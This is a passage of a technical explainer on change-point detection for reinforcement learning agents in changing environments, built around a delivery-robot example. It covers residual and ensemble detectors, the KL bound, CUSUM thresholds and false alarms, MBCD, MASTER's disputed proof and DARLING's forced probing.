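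(19 × 0.02 + 0.40) / 20 = 0.039.

One variable increased twentyfold, but the average less than doubled. With 200 variables, the average would rise only from 0.02 to about 0.022, a change that is easy to mistake for noise.

When Domberg and Schildbach tested a model car with socks on its rear wheels, the average observation residual fluctuated more but otherwise barely changed. The residual for angular velocity (how fast the car turns) had a clear peak. They attribute the weak overall signal to averaging.

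Monitoring each variable separately increases the chance of a false alarm, because any of the monitors can raise one. If 20 independent monitors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm in an hour, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Engineers can make each monitor less sensitive to compensate, but this loses some of the benefit of monitoring the variables separately.

Another approach measures error in the model's internal description of the situation, which avoids treating thousands of pixels as separate variables. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, did this using a loss that DreamerV3 already computes during training. The loss measures how much the model's prediction of the next internal state differs from its estimate once the observation arrives. Yang first tried the same quantity on single new steps, but it was too weak and noisy to trigger an alarm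 reliably. With the training loss, the detector responded 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled in a simulated walking task.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Engineers can also train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ more where the models had less training data.

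Disagreement therefore reveals unfamiliar situations, such as a strange carpet or a rarely visited lift lobby. It can also be computed before the robot acts, because the models need only the current observation and a proposed action. For the same reason, it misses some important changes. Suppose a worn motor halves the robot's speed on ordinary tiles. Five models might predict that it will advance 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 metres in the next second. They agree almost perfectly, but the robot advances only 0.25 metres. The models receive the same input as before the wear, so with fixed weights they make the same predictions and their disagreement does not increase.

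The residual and the disagreement between models are more useful together. A large residual where the models agree suggests that the dynamics have changed. Strong disagreement suggests that the models lack data about that part of the environment, whether or not anything there has changed.

Some ensemble detectors therefore compare the models' predictions with the outcome. One is the Recurrent Implicit Quantile Network (RIQN), which Danesh and Fern introduced in 2021. It draws predictions from several models, averages their distance from the actual value of each variable, and applies CUSUM to each variable separately. This avoids the averaging problem, but an engineer has to set a threshold and a drift tolerance for each environment.

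### The Kullback–Leibler bound

Choosing a threshold requires some idea of how large the change will be, which is awkward if nobody foresaw the change. Zollicoffer and colleagues tried to remove this choice. Their detector uses the internal predictions of DreamerV2 and compares them by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(z) log (p(z) / q(z)).

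It is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

DreamerV2 keeps a summary h of recent history and describes the present situation by a code z. After the current image x arrives, the model computes the distribution p(z | h, x), which uses everything it has. The detector measures how far three poorer estimates are from this full one:

- S = KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)], for the estimate from history without the image. This is the model's surprise at the image.
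- I = KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)], for the estimate from the image with an empty history h₀.
- B = KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)], for the estimate with neither.

The detector raises an alarm when the surprise S exceeds the limit B − I. In familiar conditions, the history and the image are each informative, so S and I are small compared with B. If S = 1, I = 2 and B = 8, the limit is 6 and there is no alarm. If an unfamiliar image makes the history misleading and is itself hard to interpret, S might rise to 5 and I to 4. The limit then falls to 4, which is below S, so the detector raises an alarm. If I exceeds B, the limit is negative and an alarm is certain, because S is never negative.

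The detector derives its limit on surprise from the model at every step, so nobody has to guess how large a novelty will be. However, it has no setting for an engineer who would accept more false alarms in return for faster detection. The rule also depends on successful training, because early in training the surprise exceeds the limit and the detector treats everything as new.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the bound in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robot-control tasks with image input. They trained each agent in the original environment, introduced a change, and recorded 300 episodes without further training. They compared the bound with RIQN and with a simpler detector of their own, PP-Mare, which compares the pixels of two images generated by the world model, one before the model receives the real image and one after. They tuned RIQN and PP-Mare for each environment.

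The false-positive rate of the KL bound was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. PP-Mare reached 4% in the Atari game Boxing and 3% in a grid world. RIQN averaged 31% in Atari games and 28% in the control tasks, and reached 52% in the grid world. Even 1% may be too high for a robot. If that rate applies to each time step, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would stop for a false alarm about every ten seconds.

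The next table gives the average detection delay in steps for some of the changes.

| Task and change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars become invisible | at most 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Kangaroo, monkeys disabled | 1.0 | 41.3 | 93.1 |
| Walker, higher friction | 5.9 | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| Walker, lower friction | 17.3 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Cart and pole, lower damping | 20.2 | 110.8 | 5.3 |
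| Quadruped, lower damping | 89.8 | 49.1 | 94.3 |

The KL bound detected most of the visible changes almost at once, but it was less consistent on changes to friction and damping. For the quadruped with lower damping, its surprise score had an AUC of 0.512, and the other two detectors scored lower. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random changed case than to a random unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. RIQN's short delay on the cart and pole is weak evidence of fast detection because its false-positive rate there was as high as 68%, and a detector that raises false alarms that often is likely to raise one soon after a change by chance.

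The choice of world model also affects how quickly changes are detected. Zollicoffer and colleagues repeated the Freeway tests with a model based on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. False positives stayed at or below 1%, but average detection delays rose to between 2.8 and 13.4 steps.

### Lasting changes, single oddities and unfamiliar places

Zollicoffer and colleagues distinguish a novelty, which is a permanent change in the observations or dynamics, from an anomaly, which happens once. For the corridor robot, the thick carpet is a novelty, while a hand that briefly covers the camera is an anomaly. Only a novelty calls for retraining, but either may be a reason to stop.

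The KL bound alone doesn't distinguish brief changes from lasting ones. It compares quantities from a single moment, so a briefly covered camera might violate it just as a new floor does. Every changed episode in the experiments contained a lasting change, so the results don't show how the detector would treat brief ones. Telling them apart requires evidence from several moments, which means waiting longer before adapting.

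An unchanged place can also look new to an agent that has never been there. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where it always started on the left of a door and walked to a goal on the right. They then disabled the goal and checked whether the detectors flagged the agent's contact with it. The KL bound was 49% accurate, PP-Mare 46% and RIQN 21%. The KL bound often reacted first to the view of the door from the far side, which had not changed but which the agent had never had a reason to look at. When they trained another agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 91%.

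The corridor robot would have the same difficulty in the lift lobby. An alarm there is a useful warning that the policy has little relevant experience, but the building has not changed. A system that concluded it had might discard good data about the corridor.

### The distribution of states and actions

The agent's own behaviour can also signal that the environment has changed. In *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2024), Liu, Lu and colleagues record sequences of states, actions and rewards, and use a neural network to turn each sequence into a vector. They then compare the vectors from one round of training with those from the round before.

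Liu and colleagues compare the two sets of points using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Suppose a robot's speeds on three trips over tiles were 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second, and on three trips over carpet 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The average distance is smallest when each value is paired with the one of the same rank, so the Wasserstein distance is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.53. They prefer this measure to KL divergence because it still works when the two sets don't overlap, which is common after an abrupt change.

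They use a permutation test to decide whether a distance is large. The test mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times, and computes the distance for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a distance at least as large as the original. Six speeds can be split into two sets of three in 20 ways. Only the original split and the same split with the sets swapped give a distance as large as 0.53, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%, which is above the usual 5% limit. With five trips on each floor and equally clear separation, it would be 2/252, or 0.8%.

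Liu and colleagues present this as detection without a manual threshold. Someone still has to choose the p-value that counts as a change, but a p-value has the same meaning in every environment, unlike a distance. With a 5% threshold and no real change, the test would raise a false alarm about once in 20 rounds. The test also assumes that behaviour changes only when the environment does, which isn't true of a policy that is still learning.

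They tested the method against several others, including the reward trigger from CRLMaze, in the Doom-based game ViZDoom. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes the detector found. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Change | Behaviour distance | Reward trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting and wall textures | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Texture of the medical kits | 0.90 | 0.35 |
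| Fewer enemies | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| New map and new task | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The reward trigger did worst when the medical kits changed texture, and Liu and colleagues note that it seemed prone to false detections there. Their own method did worst when the number of enemies fell, which they say is because this change had a smaller immediate effect on behaviour. An agent that has learned to survive many enemies can behave the same way against a few.

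The behaviour method also did worse when changes were more frequent, scoring 0.89 with two changes in a run but 0.56 with nine. The policy did not have time to settle between the more frequent changes, so there was no stable behaviour to compare with.

Liu's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, describes related signals, including the distance between a network's weights before and after an update. In a pole-balancing task, this distance shifted noticeably when the environment changed. It can be measured only while the agent is training, so it can't be used to decide when a fixed policy should start adapting.

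### Changes in places the policy never visits

All the detectors described so far are passive, meaning that they analyse whatever data the policy happens to produce. No passive detector can find a change that doesn't alter the distribution of those data. The probability that a policy π produces a particular sequence of states and actions is the product of the starting-state probability, the action probabilities π(aₜ | sₜ) and the transition probabilities P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). If P changes only for actions that the policy never takes in the states concerned, every sequence the agent can experience has the same probability as before, so no statistical test on those data can detect the change better than chance.

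When workmen clear the unused corridor, for example, the robot keeps using the passage, its predictions for the passage remain accurate, and its behaviour and returns stay the same. If it enters the corridor by chance on one trip in 200 and makes 20 trips a day, it will take ten days on average to get its first evidence of the change.

Balloch reproduced the problem in LavaProof, the experiment in which deadly lava became safe. In a small grid maze, lava lay along the side nearest the goal. Touching it during training ended the episode, so the agent learned a longer route. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 − t/640, where t is the number of steps. The score before the change was about 0.97, or roughly 18 steps, and the best route after it scored about 0.99, or roughly 6 steps.

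Balloch compared three agents. DreamerV2 trains its policy entirely on experience generated by its neural world model. PPO, a widely used algorithm, has no world model and learns directly from real experience. WorldCloner, which Balloch helped develop, combines a PPO policy with a world model made of explicit rules. Each rule gives the effect of an action when certain features of the situation lie within given ranges. For example, using the yellow key in front of the locked door will unlock it.

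WorldCloner detects changes by checking these rules, and raises an alarm when the same rule fails twice in a row or when its predictions repeatedly fail in the same state. It can then correct a rule from a single observation, and it trains its policy on a mixture of 60% real and 40% imagined experience. Requiring two failures was a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. It suits a grid world in which every action has a definite result. Two failures in a row would be much weaker evidence of a change for a robot on a real floor, where wheels sometimes slip.

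WorldCloner adapted to the safe lava after about 83,000 steps and PPO after about 139,000, but DreamerV2 never found the shortcut, even after 2.5 million steps in several runs. DreamerV2 adapted faster than WorldCloner when Balloch changed which key opened a door (530,000 steps versus 980,000), and the two took about equally long when harmless lava became deadly. In both of those cases, the agent's usual route stopped working, so it was bound to encounter evidence of the change.

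Balloch attributes the failure to how DreamerV2 learns. Its world model still predicted that lava was deadly, so the policy trained in imagination avoided it. The old route still reached the goal, and the agent collected no experience that could correct the model. The policies of PPO and WorldCloner varied slightly between attempts, so they eventually touched the lava, but both needed more than 25,000 steps to react.

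PPO found the shortcut without a detector, so WorldCloner's detector was not necessary for this result. The detector could register the change only after the agent had entered the lava by chance. WorldCloner's rules may well have helped it learn faster from that point, though three runs per agent are too few to measure the advantage precisely. In a separate experiment with safe lava, Balloch compared agents that used different exploration methods, which encourage an agent to try unfamiliar actions. Only some of the agents found the shortcut.

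An agent can also get the missing evidence by forced probing, which means occasionally testing an option that its policy would otherwise avoid. For the corridor robot, the worst result of a probe is a slow trip over carpet. In the maze, probing lava that is still deadly ends the episode, and a real machine might not be able to start another.

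## Detection thresholds, false alarms and delay

The corridor robot's returns and prediction residuals fluctuate even when nothing in the building changes, so a detector needs a threshold above which it treats a fluctuation as a change. Statisticians have worked out the exact trade-off between delay and false alarms for signals whose behaviour before and after the change is known. A robot with a learned world model usually doesn't meet that condition, so the formulas are a starting point for its detector but don't guarantee its delay or false-alarm rate.

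### False-alarm rate and worst-case delay

Let C be the change-point and Γ the step at which the detector raises its alarm. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, use two standard measures:

false-alarm rate = 1 / E[Γ | C = ∞]

worst-case delay = sup E[Γ − C | Γ ≥ C, C = c], over all change-points c.

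Here C = ∞ means that no change occurs. If a detector runs for an average of 10,000 steps on an unchanged floor before its first alarm, its false-alarm rate is 0.0001 per step. The worst-case delay is the average delay for the change-point that makes this average longest, excluding runs in which a false alarm came first.

A detector can eliminate delay by raising an alarm at every step, or eliminate false alarms by never raising one. The usual approach is therefore to fix the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and look for the detector with the shortest worst-case delay within that limit.

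### CUSUM

When the distributions before and after the change are known, CUSUM comes close to solving this problem. Let p₀ be the probability (or probability density) of an observation before the change and p₁ its probability after. At each step the detector computes the log-likelihood ratio

Lₜ = log (p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)),

which is positive if the new observation xₜ fits the changed environment better. It adds these up, but never lets the sum fall below zero:

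Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Lₜ), with W₀ = 0.

The alarm comes at the first step where W exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose a signal from the robot's wheels has a standard deviation of 1, and its average shifts from 0 to 1 when the floor changes. If both distributions are Gaussian, L is x − ½ for a reading x. Readings of 0.2, −0.5, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 give L values of −0.3, −1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.1, and W values of 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4.

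The reset at zero matters because L is negative on average before the change. Without the reset, 10,000 steps before the change would bring the sum to about −5,000. The sum would then rise by about 0.5 per step after the change, so it would need about another 10,000 steps to return to zero.

Setting h = |log α| keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, a result that Alegre and colleagues take from a 1971 paper by Lorden. A short argument shows why:

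1. While nothing has changed, the ratio p₁/p₀ has an expected value of Σ p₀(x) · p₁(x)/p₀(x) = Σ p₁(x) = 1. The product of all the ratios since the last reset also keeps an expected value of 1.
2. If a quantity is never negative and keeps an expected value of 1, the chance that it ever reaches some number K is at most 1/K.
3. W exceeds h only if the product exceeds eʰ, which is 1/α. So each time W starts from zero, the chance that it reaches the threshold before the next reset is at most α.
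4. On average it therefore takes at least 1/α starts to produce an alarm. Each start uses up at least one step, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps.

After the change, W rises on average by the expected value of log(p₁/p₀) under p₁. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p₁ from p₀. The delay is therefore roughly the height of the threshold divided by the average rise:

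delay ≈ |log α| / KL[p₁ ‖ p₀].

Alegre and colleagues also cite Lai's 1998 proof that this is the shortest possible delay as α approaches zero.

### What a lower false-alarm rate costs

For a Gaussian signal whose average shifts by m standard deviations, the divergence is m²/2. The table gives the resulting delays in steps.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Divergence | Delay at α = 0.0001 | Delay at α = 0.000001 |
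|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 111 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 | 2,760 |

Detection delay depends far more on the size of the change than on the false-alarm rate. A shift one tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to detect, whereas cutting false alarms a hundredfold makes the delay only 50% longer. If the robot takes 20 readings a second, it detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 0.9 seconds and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in about 92 seconds, which is longer than four deliveries on tiles.

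A common alternative is to raise an alarm whenever a single reading lies more than three standard deviations from its average. Independent Gaussian readings do this with probability 0.0027, so on an unchanged floor the rule fires about every 370 steps, or every 18.5 seconds at 20 readings a second. It is also slower to detect moderate changes. After a shift of one standard deviation, it takes about 44 steps on average, against 18 for CUSUM at a much lower false-alarm rate. After a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, it fires about every 350 steps, almost as rarely as before, so an alarm is almost no evidence that the floor has changed. The rule tests each reading separately, so it ignores the combined evidence of many small deviations in the same direction.

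### Why most alarms may be false

When real changes are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector's false-alarm rate is low. Suppose the rate is 0.0001 per step, a real change occurs every 100,000 steps, and the detector finds every change. In 100,000 steps, it raises about ten false alarms and one true one, so about ten alarms in eleven are false.

The problem is worse for the corridor robot. It takes 20 readings a second for eight hours a day, or 576,000 readings daily, which means about 58 false alarms a day at this false-alarm rate. If workmen change a floor once every 20 working days, the robot raises about 1,150 false alarms for each real change.

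CUSUM can correct this with little added delay when its assumptions hold. For the robot to expect only one false alarm per real change, the false-alarm rate must be one in 11.5 million steps. This raises the threshold from 9.2 to 16.3 and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 18 steps to 33, or 1.6 seconds. The extra 0.7 seconds makes no practical difference to a robot that needs a few hundred trips to learn a new route. It may matter for a fault that could cause a collision, but the robot can slow down after a weak warning and wait for stronger evidence before it retrains.

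### Correlated readings and imperfect models

These figures assume that p₀ and p₁ are correct and that successive readings are independent. Neither assumption is safe for a robot, because consecutive readings come from nearly the same place on the floor at nearly the same speed, and the prediction comes from a network that makes errors.

For example, suppose a slight slope or a draught makes the wheel signal take a new Gaussian value every ten steps and hold it in between. The detector counts each value ten times, so one value above 1.42 adds more than 9.21 to W, enough to raise an alarm even if W starts at zero. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 1.42 about 8% of the time, so false alarms come at least once every 130 steps on average, although the threshold was supposed to allow no more than one in 10,000. The three-standard-deviation rule fires on the same share of steps as before, but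 its alarms arrive in groups of ten.

The proof above still works for correlated observations if p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the next observation given all the data the detector has so far, because each ratio then still has an expected value of 1. A world model can provide such probabilities. Correlation is still a problem when it comes from something the model leaves out, such as the slope.

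A small constant error in the model can also invalidate the guarantee. If the wheel signal averages 0.6 on unchanged tiles instead of 0, then L averages 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The sum then rises even without a change and crosses the threshold in under 100 steps (five seconds) on average.

Errors in p₁ cause missed changes. A detector built for a shift of 1 has an average L of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 when the real shift is only 0.1, so its sum keeps returning to zero. It responds reliably only to shifts larger than half the one it was built for. Building it for a shift of 0.1 avoids this, but then it takes about 97 steps to detect a shift of 1.

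Engineers can measure the real false-alarm rate by running the detector on recordings from an unchanged environment. This is easy for a rate of one in 10,000 steps. For a rate of one in 11.5 million, a month of recordings would contain about one false alarm, which is too few to tell whether the detector meets its target or raises three times as many false alarms as it should.

### MBCD: CUSUM with learned models

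The algorithm that Alegre and colleagues built on this theory is called Model-Based RL Context Detection, or MBCD. It keeps a library of contexts. Each has its own world model, replay buffer and policy, so the robot can return to an old policy when an old context comes back. The world model is an ensemble of five networks that together predict an average and a spread for each part of the next state and for the reward. At every step, MBCD does the following:

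1. It chooses an action with the current context's policy and records the next state and the reward.
2. For each other context in the library, it adds log(pₖ/p_current) to a score Wₖ, with a reset at zero. Here pₖ is the probability that context k's model gave to what happened. The score rises if that model predicts better than the current one.
3. It updates one more score for a context that isn't in the library. There is no model of such a context, so MBCD gives every outcome the probability that the current model would give to something δ standard deviations from its prediction.
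4. If no score exceeds h, the context stays the same. Otherwise MBCD switches to the context with the highest score, resets all the scores and deletes its simulated experience. If the winner is the unknown context, MBCD adds an untrained model and an empty buffer to the library, and copies the old policy as a starting point.
5. It stores the new experience in the buffer of the chosen context. Every 250 steps it updates that context's model, uses the model to simulate more experience, and trains the policy on the real and simulated data together.

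For a single variable, the score in step 3 changes by (z² − δ²)/2, where z is the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the outcome. With δ = 2, an ordinary error of one standard deviation lowers the score by 1.5. An error of ten standard deviations raises it by 48, so three in a row push the score past even a threshold of 100.

Alegre and colleagues used that threshold in their main experiments. It corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³, so by the formula false alarms would effectively never happen. This suggests that the formula is no longer informative at that threshold, because any false alarm that does occur will come from an error in a learned model, which the formula does not account for. The proof also does not strictly cover the score for an unknown context. MBCD defines that context using the observation it has just made, so the score is not a true likelihood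 ratio.

To allow for models trained on too little data, MBCD does not test for changes after entering a new context until the predictions of the five networks largely agree. It can't detect a change that comes during this warm-up. Alegre and colleagues argue that some such warm-up is unavoidable, since no method can handle every sequence of arbitrarily fast changes.

The main tests used Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints and a 17-variable state. Its reward depends on how closely it keeps to a target speed. Alegre and colleagues introduced joint faults (a joint stopped working or turned the wrong way), a headwind and new target speeds. They compared MBCD with MBPO, a similar algorithm that has only one world model and one policy, and with SAC, which has no world model.

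When each of the first three contexts first appeared, MBCD and MBPO performed about equally well, and both temporarily lost reward. From about step 160,000, the runner began to encounter contexts similar to earlier ones. MBCD identified them within a few steps and then performed nearly optimally, while MBPO had to relearn. SAC never performed reasonably well before the context changed again. In another test, the context changed every 25 steps after initial training. MBCD performed almost as well as an ideal agent that started with the best policy for every context and detected each change immediately.

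MBCD used its model of normal conditions for the headwind instead of creating a new context. In the long run, this reduced reward only slightly, because the wind barely changed how the runner moved and one policy could handle both conditions. A detector that reacted to every statistically detectable change would have started training an unnecessary policy.

The decision was right, but MBCD based it on the size of the prediction errors, not on their importance for the task. For the same reason, it could create a needless context for the patterned carpet, or fail to detect a slight loss of grip near a staircase, where the robot should drive much more slowly.

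A change that affects only one variable can also go undetected. With 17 state variables and the reward, the squared errors must add up to more than 18 × 2² = 72 before the score for an unknown context rises. Ordinary errors in 17 of these 18 quantities contribute about 17, so the error in the remaining one must be about 7.4 standard deviations. This is a milder form of the averaging problem that hid the loss of grip in Domberg and Schildbach's model car.

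### Dynamic regret and restarting

Detection delay counts steps, but what a delay costs depends on how badly the old policy does in the new context. Dynamic regret measures that cost. Over T episodes it is

R = Σ (V*ₜ − Vₜ), with t running from 1 to T,

where V*ₜ is the expected return of the best policy for the context in episode t and Vₜ is the expected return of the policy that the agent actually used.

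On the thick carpet, the side passage is the best route and returns −30, while the old route returns −40. If the robot makes five more trips by the old route before it switches, its dynamic regret is 5 × 10 = 50. Once it uses the side passage, its regret stops growing, even though every delivery still takes longer than it did on tiles, because dynamic regret compares the robot only with the best it could do in the current conditions. A false alarm that makes the robot try the side passage on bare tiles also adds 10 to its regret for each such trip.

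The simplest response to an alarm is a restart, in which the agent discards what it has learned and runs its learning algorithm again from the beginning. Many algorithms for stationary environments have a regret that grows in proportion to √T. Suppose N changes divide the run into N + 1 equal parts and the agent restarts exactly at each change. Its total regret is then proportional to

(N + 1) · √(T / (N + 1)) = √((N + 1)T).

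With 10,000 episodes and no changes, this gives 100 units of regret. Three evenly spaced changes split the run into four parts of 2,500 episodes, and each part adds 50 units, for a total of 200. The regret per episode still falls as the run gets longer if the number of changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

This calculation assumes that the agent knows when to restart. Some algorithms restart on a fixed schedule, but choosing a good schedule requires knowing roughly how often the environment will change. Others restart after an alarm, which requires no such knowledge if the detector works.

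### MASTER

In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) proposed MASTER, an algorithm that turns almost any suitable learning algorithm for stationary environments into one for changing environments. It doesn't need to know the number or size of the changes. Its dynamic regret has a bound proportional to √(LT), apart from logarithmic factors, where L is the number of changes plus one. Wei and Luo also gave a bound for environments that change gradually.

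MASTER detects change by checking two guarantees of its underlying learning algorithm, which keeps an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. In a stationary environment, this estimate stays above the true best reward with high probability, and the average gap between the estimate and the rewards received shrinks as the algorithm learns. MASTER restarts if either guarantee fails.

If the rewards fall well short of the estimate, something has got worse. MASTER can check this easily because it has both quantities. An improvement, such as the cleared corridor, is harder to detect because the agent seldom tries options that used to be poor.

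MASTER therefore starts fresh copies of the learning algorithm at random times and runs them for various lengths of time. A fresh copy has no data about the carpet, so it explores both routes and finds that the corridor is fast again. If its average reward is well above the old optimistic estimate, the improvement test fires. A block of 1,024 rounds has 16 slots for 64-round copies. MASTER fills each slot with probability √(64/1024) = ¼, so it runs about four of these copies. Longer copies get a larger share of the block because they can detect smaller improvements.

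Wei and Luo's paper contains no experiments. In 2024, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined how large a change has to be before the tests can respond. Rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1, so no average can exceed an estimate by more than 1. For a run of T rounds, the threshold of the improvement test is at least

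54 (log₂ T + 1) log(T/δ) / √T,

where δ is the failure probability that the user accepts and must be below 1. Even if δ is almost 1, the threshold for a million rounds is 15.6, so the test can't fire whatever happens. It drops to 1 only at about 1.24 billion rounds.

Gerogiannis and colleagues give a minimum of 1.24 billion rounds for the whole detection mechanism. The shortfall test has a threshold one third as high, and the same calculation gives a minimum of about 80 million rounds for that test alone. The difference hardly matters in practice, because in tasks with separate episodes a round is a whole episode. A robot that makes 20 trips a day would need about 170,000 years to complete 1.24 billion rounds and 11,000 years to complete 80 million.

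These are best cases because they assume the largest change the reward scale allows. If the test statistics can't exceed 0.1, the minimum rises to about 313 billion. With the settings Wei and Luo proposed for a two-armed bandit, a learning problem with two actions and one state, the minimum is 143 billion.

Without working tests, MASTER still restarts from time to time as its blocks end, but these restarts are unrelated to changes in the environment. The guarantee is also of little use at ordinary scales. An agent that loses the maximum reward in every one of T rounds has a regret of T, and Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated that MASTER's regret bound is higher than this until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴. Both problems follow from the constants in the original analysis. An engineer could lower the thresholds until the tests fire, but the published proof would not apply to that version.

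### The disputed proof

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, April 2026) raises a more fundamental objection and claims that the proof of MASTER's regret bound contains an error.

At the start of each block, MASTER randomly chooses when to run the extra copies. Part of Wei and Luo's proof uses the probability that a copy starts at a given time, conditional on the block still running. But a block ends early when a test fires, and whether a test fires depends on which copies ran, so knowing that the block is still running changes the probabilities of the random choices. According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, the proof uses the original probabilities and treats the choices as independent, and neither is justified under this condition.

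In the main text, they say that, to their knowledge, the error cannot be fixed. They are less firm in the appendix, where they doubt that there is an easy repair but leave open that a completely different proof might succeed. The same research group repeats the claim in Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, so that paper is not independent confirmation. An error in the proof would not show that the bound is false. The problem with the thresholds is separate and remains even if the proof is sound.

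### DARLING and forced probing

DARLING, which Gerogiannis and colleagues propose as a replacement for MASTER, tests for changes in the environment directly. It runs on top of an ordinary learning algorithm and reserves some episodes for forced probing, in which the agent chooses every action at random. DARLING uses the data from these episodes only to detect changes, not to train the policy, so the learning algorithm runs between restarts as if the environment were stationary.

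In an environment with a limited number of states, DARLING keeps separate histories for each combination of state, action and step within the episode. One history contains the rewards. The others, one for each possible next state, record whether the agent arrived there (1) or not (0). Any change in the dynamics alters the average of at least one of these histories.

The distribution after the change is unknown, so DARLING can't use plain CUSUM. It uses a generalized likelihood ratio test, which tries every way of splitting a history into an earlier and a later part. For a split after k of n observations, the test computes

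k · KL[μ₁ ‖ μ] + (n − k) · KL[μ₂ ‖ μ],

where μ₁, μ₂ and μ are the averages of the earlier part, the later part and the whole history. Suppose the robot's wheels slipped in 5 of the first 50 probes at one spot and in 30 of the next 50. The averages are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.35, and the statistic is 14.8. In DARLING's experiments, the threshold for 100 observations was 12.3, so this would count as a change. With 25 slips in the later 50, the statistic would be 10.2 and there would be no alarm.

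After an alarm, DARLING restarts the learning algorithm and clears all the histories. If a change in one stretch of floor triggered an alarm, the corridor robot would lose everything it had learned about the rest of the building. MBCD instead keeps its old models and policies.

### The best possible regret

To judge how good such an algorithm is, it helps to know what no algorithm can beat. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is an environment with N abrupt changes in which its dynamic regret is at least proportional to

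√(S A H³ N T),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the number of episodes.

The proof uses environments that are almost identical. In each period between changes, one action in one state at one step leads to a reward slightly more often than the others. The proof can place an even better action wherever the algorithm would explore least. To find it, the algorithm has to spend episodes on actions that are probably inferior, and it has to search again after every change because earlier periods give no information about where the better action is now. Quadrupling the number of changes therefore doubles the unavoidable regret. A similar bound, d√(H³NT), holds for linear environments, in which d known features determine the rewards and dynamics.

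Under certain conditions, DARLING's regret matches both bounds apart from logarithmic factors. Of the earlier methods in the paper's comparison, the one that comes closest for a limited number of states must know how often changes occur, and its regret grows with N^(1/3) T^(2/3). For N = 10 changes over T = 1,000,000 episodes, and ignoring all other factors, that is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for √(NT).

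The conditions require an agent that acts at random to reach every state, at every step of the episode, with at least some probability p. They also require the changes to be far enough apart for the probes to collect enough data before and after each one. Many tasks fall far short of the first condition. If only one of two actions moves the agent forward at each of ten steps and the other sends it to a dead end, random actions reach the last state on average once in 1,024 attempts.

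"Far enough" can mean millions of episodes. Collecting n observations of one combination takes roughly An/(pq) episodes, where q is the share of episodes used for probing. For a problem with SAH = 10,000 and 50,000 episodes, DARLING's formula for q gives about one probe every 520 episodes at the start. At that rate, with four actions (A = 4), p = 0.01 and n = 50, collecting the data would take about ten million episodes.

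### What the experiments tested

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten small simulated problems, five of them linear, for 50,000 episodes each. The problems included mazes of connected rooms and a combination lock. Changes came at random intervals, averaging up to 659 per run, and some tests used gradual change instead. In every test, DARLING collected more reward than all its competitors, including MASTER and algorithms that knew how often the environment would change. It took 0.83 milliseconds per episode on the problems with a limited number of states and 1.67 on the linear ones.

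The paper points out that almost all of these tests violated the theory's conditions. The algorithm's success in them is encouraging for its usefulness, but the theorem can't explain it. With 659 changes, a context lasts about 76 episodes. At one probe every 520 episodes, most contexts would pass without a probe, so the algorithm's advantage when changes are this frequent can't come from detecting each one. It may come partly from restarting at a better rate than the competitors, or from the underlying learning algorithms, which differed between methods.

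None of the ten problems involved camera images or a physical robot. A random episode in simulation only reduces reward, but a delivery robot that chooses its motor settings at random for a whole trip could hit someone. The robot would need probes that are safe by design, such as one normal trip through the corridor.

In the group's later work on bandits, Gerogiannis and colleagues reduce the number of probes by choosing a small set of actions such that any change in the rewards affects at least one of them. In one set of tests, the agent had 100 actions, but the rewards were a linear function of ten features, so any change in the function must alter the reward of at least one of ten suitably chosen actions. Similarly, if new carpet always covers a whole corridor, the corridor robot could test a few metres and turn back.

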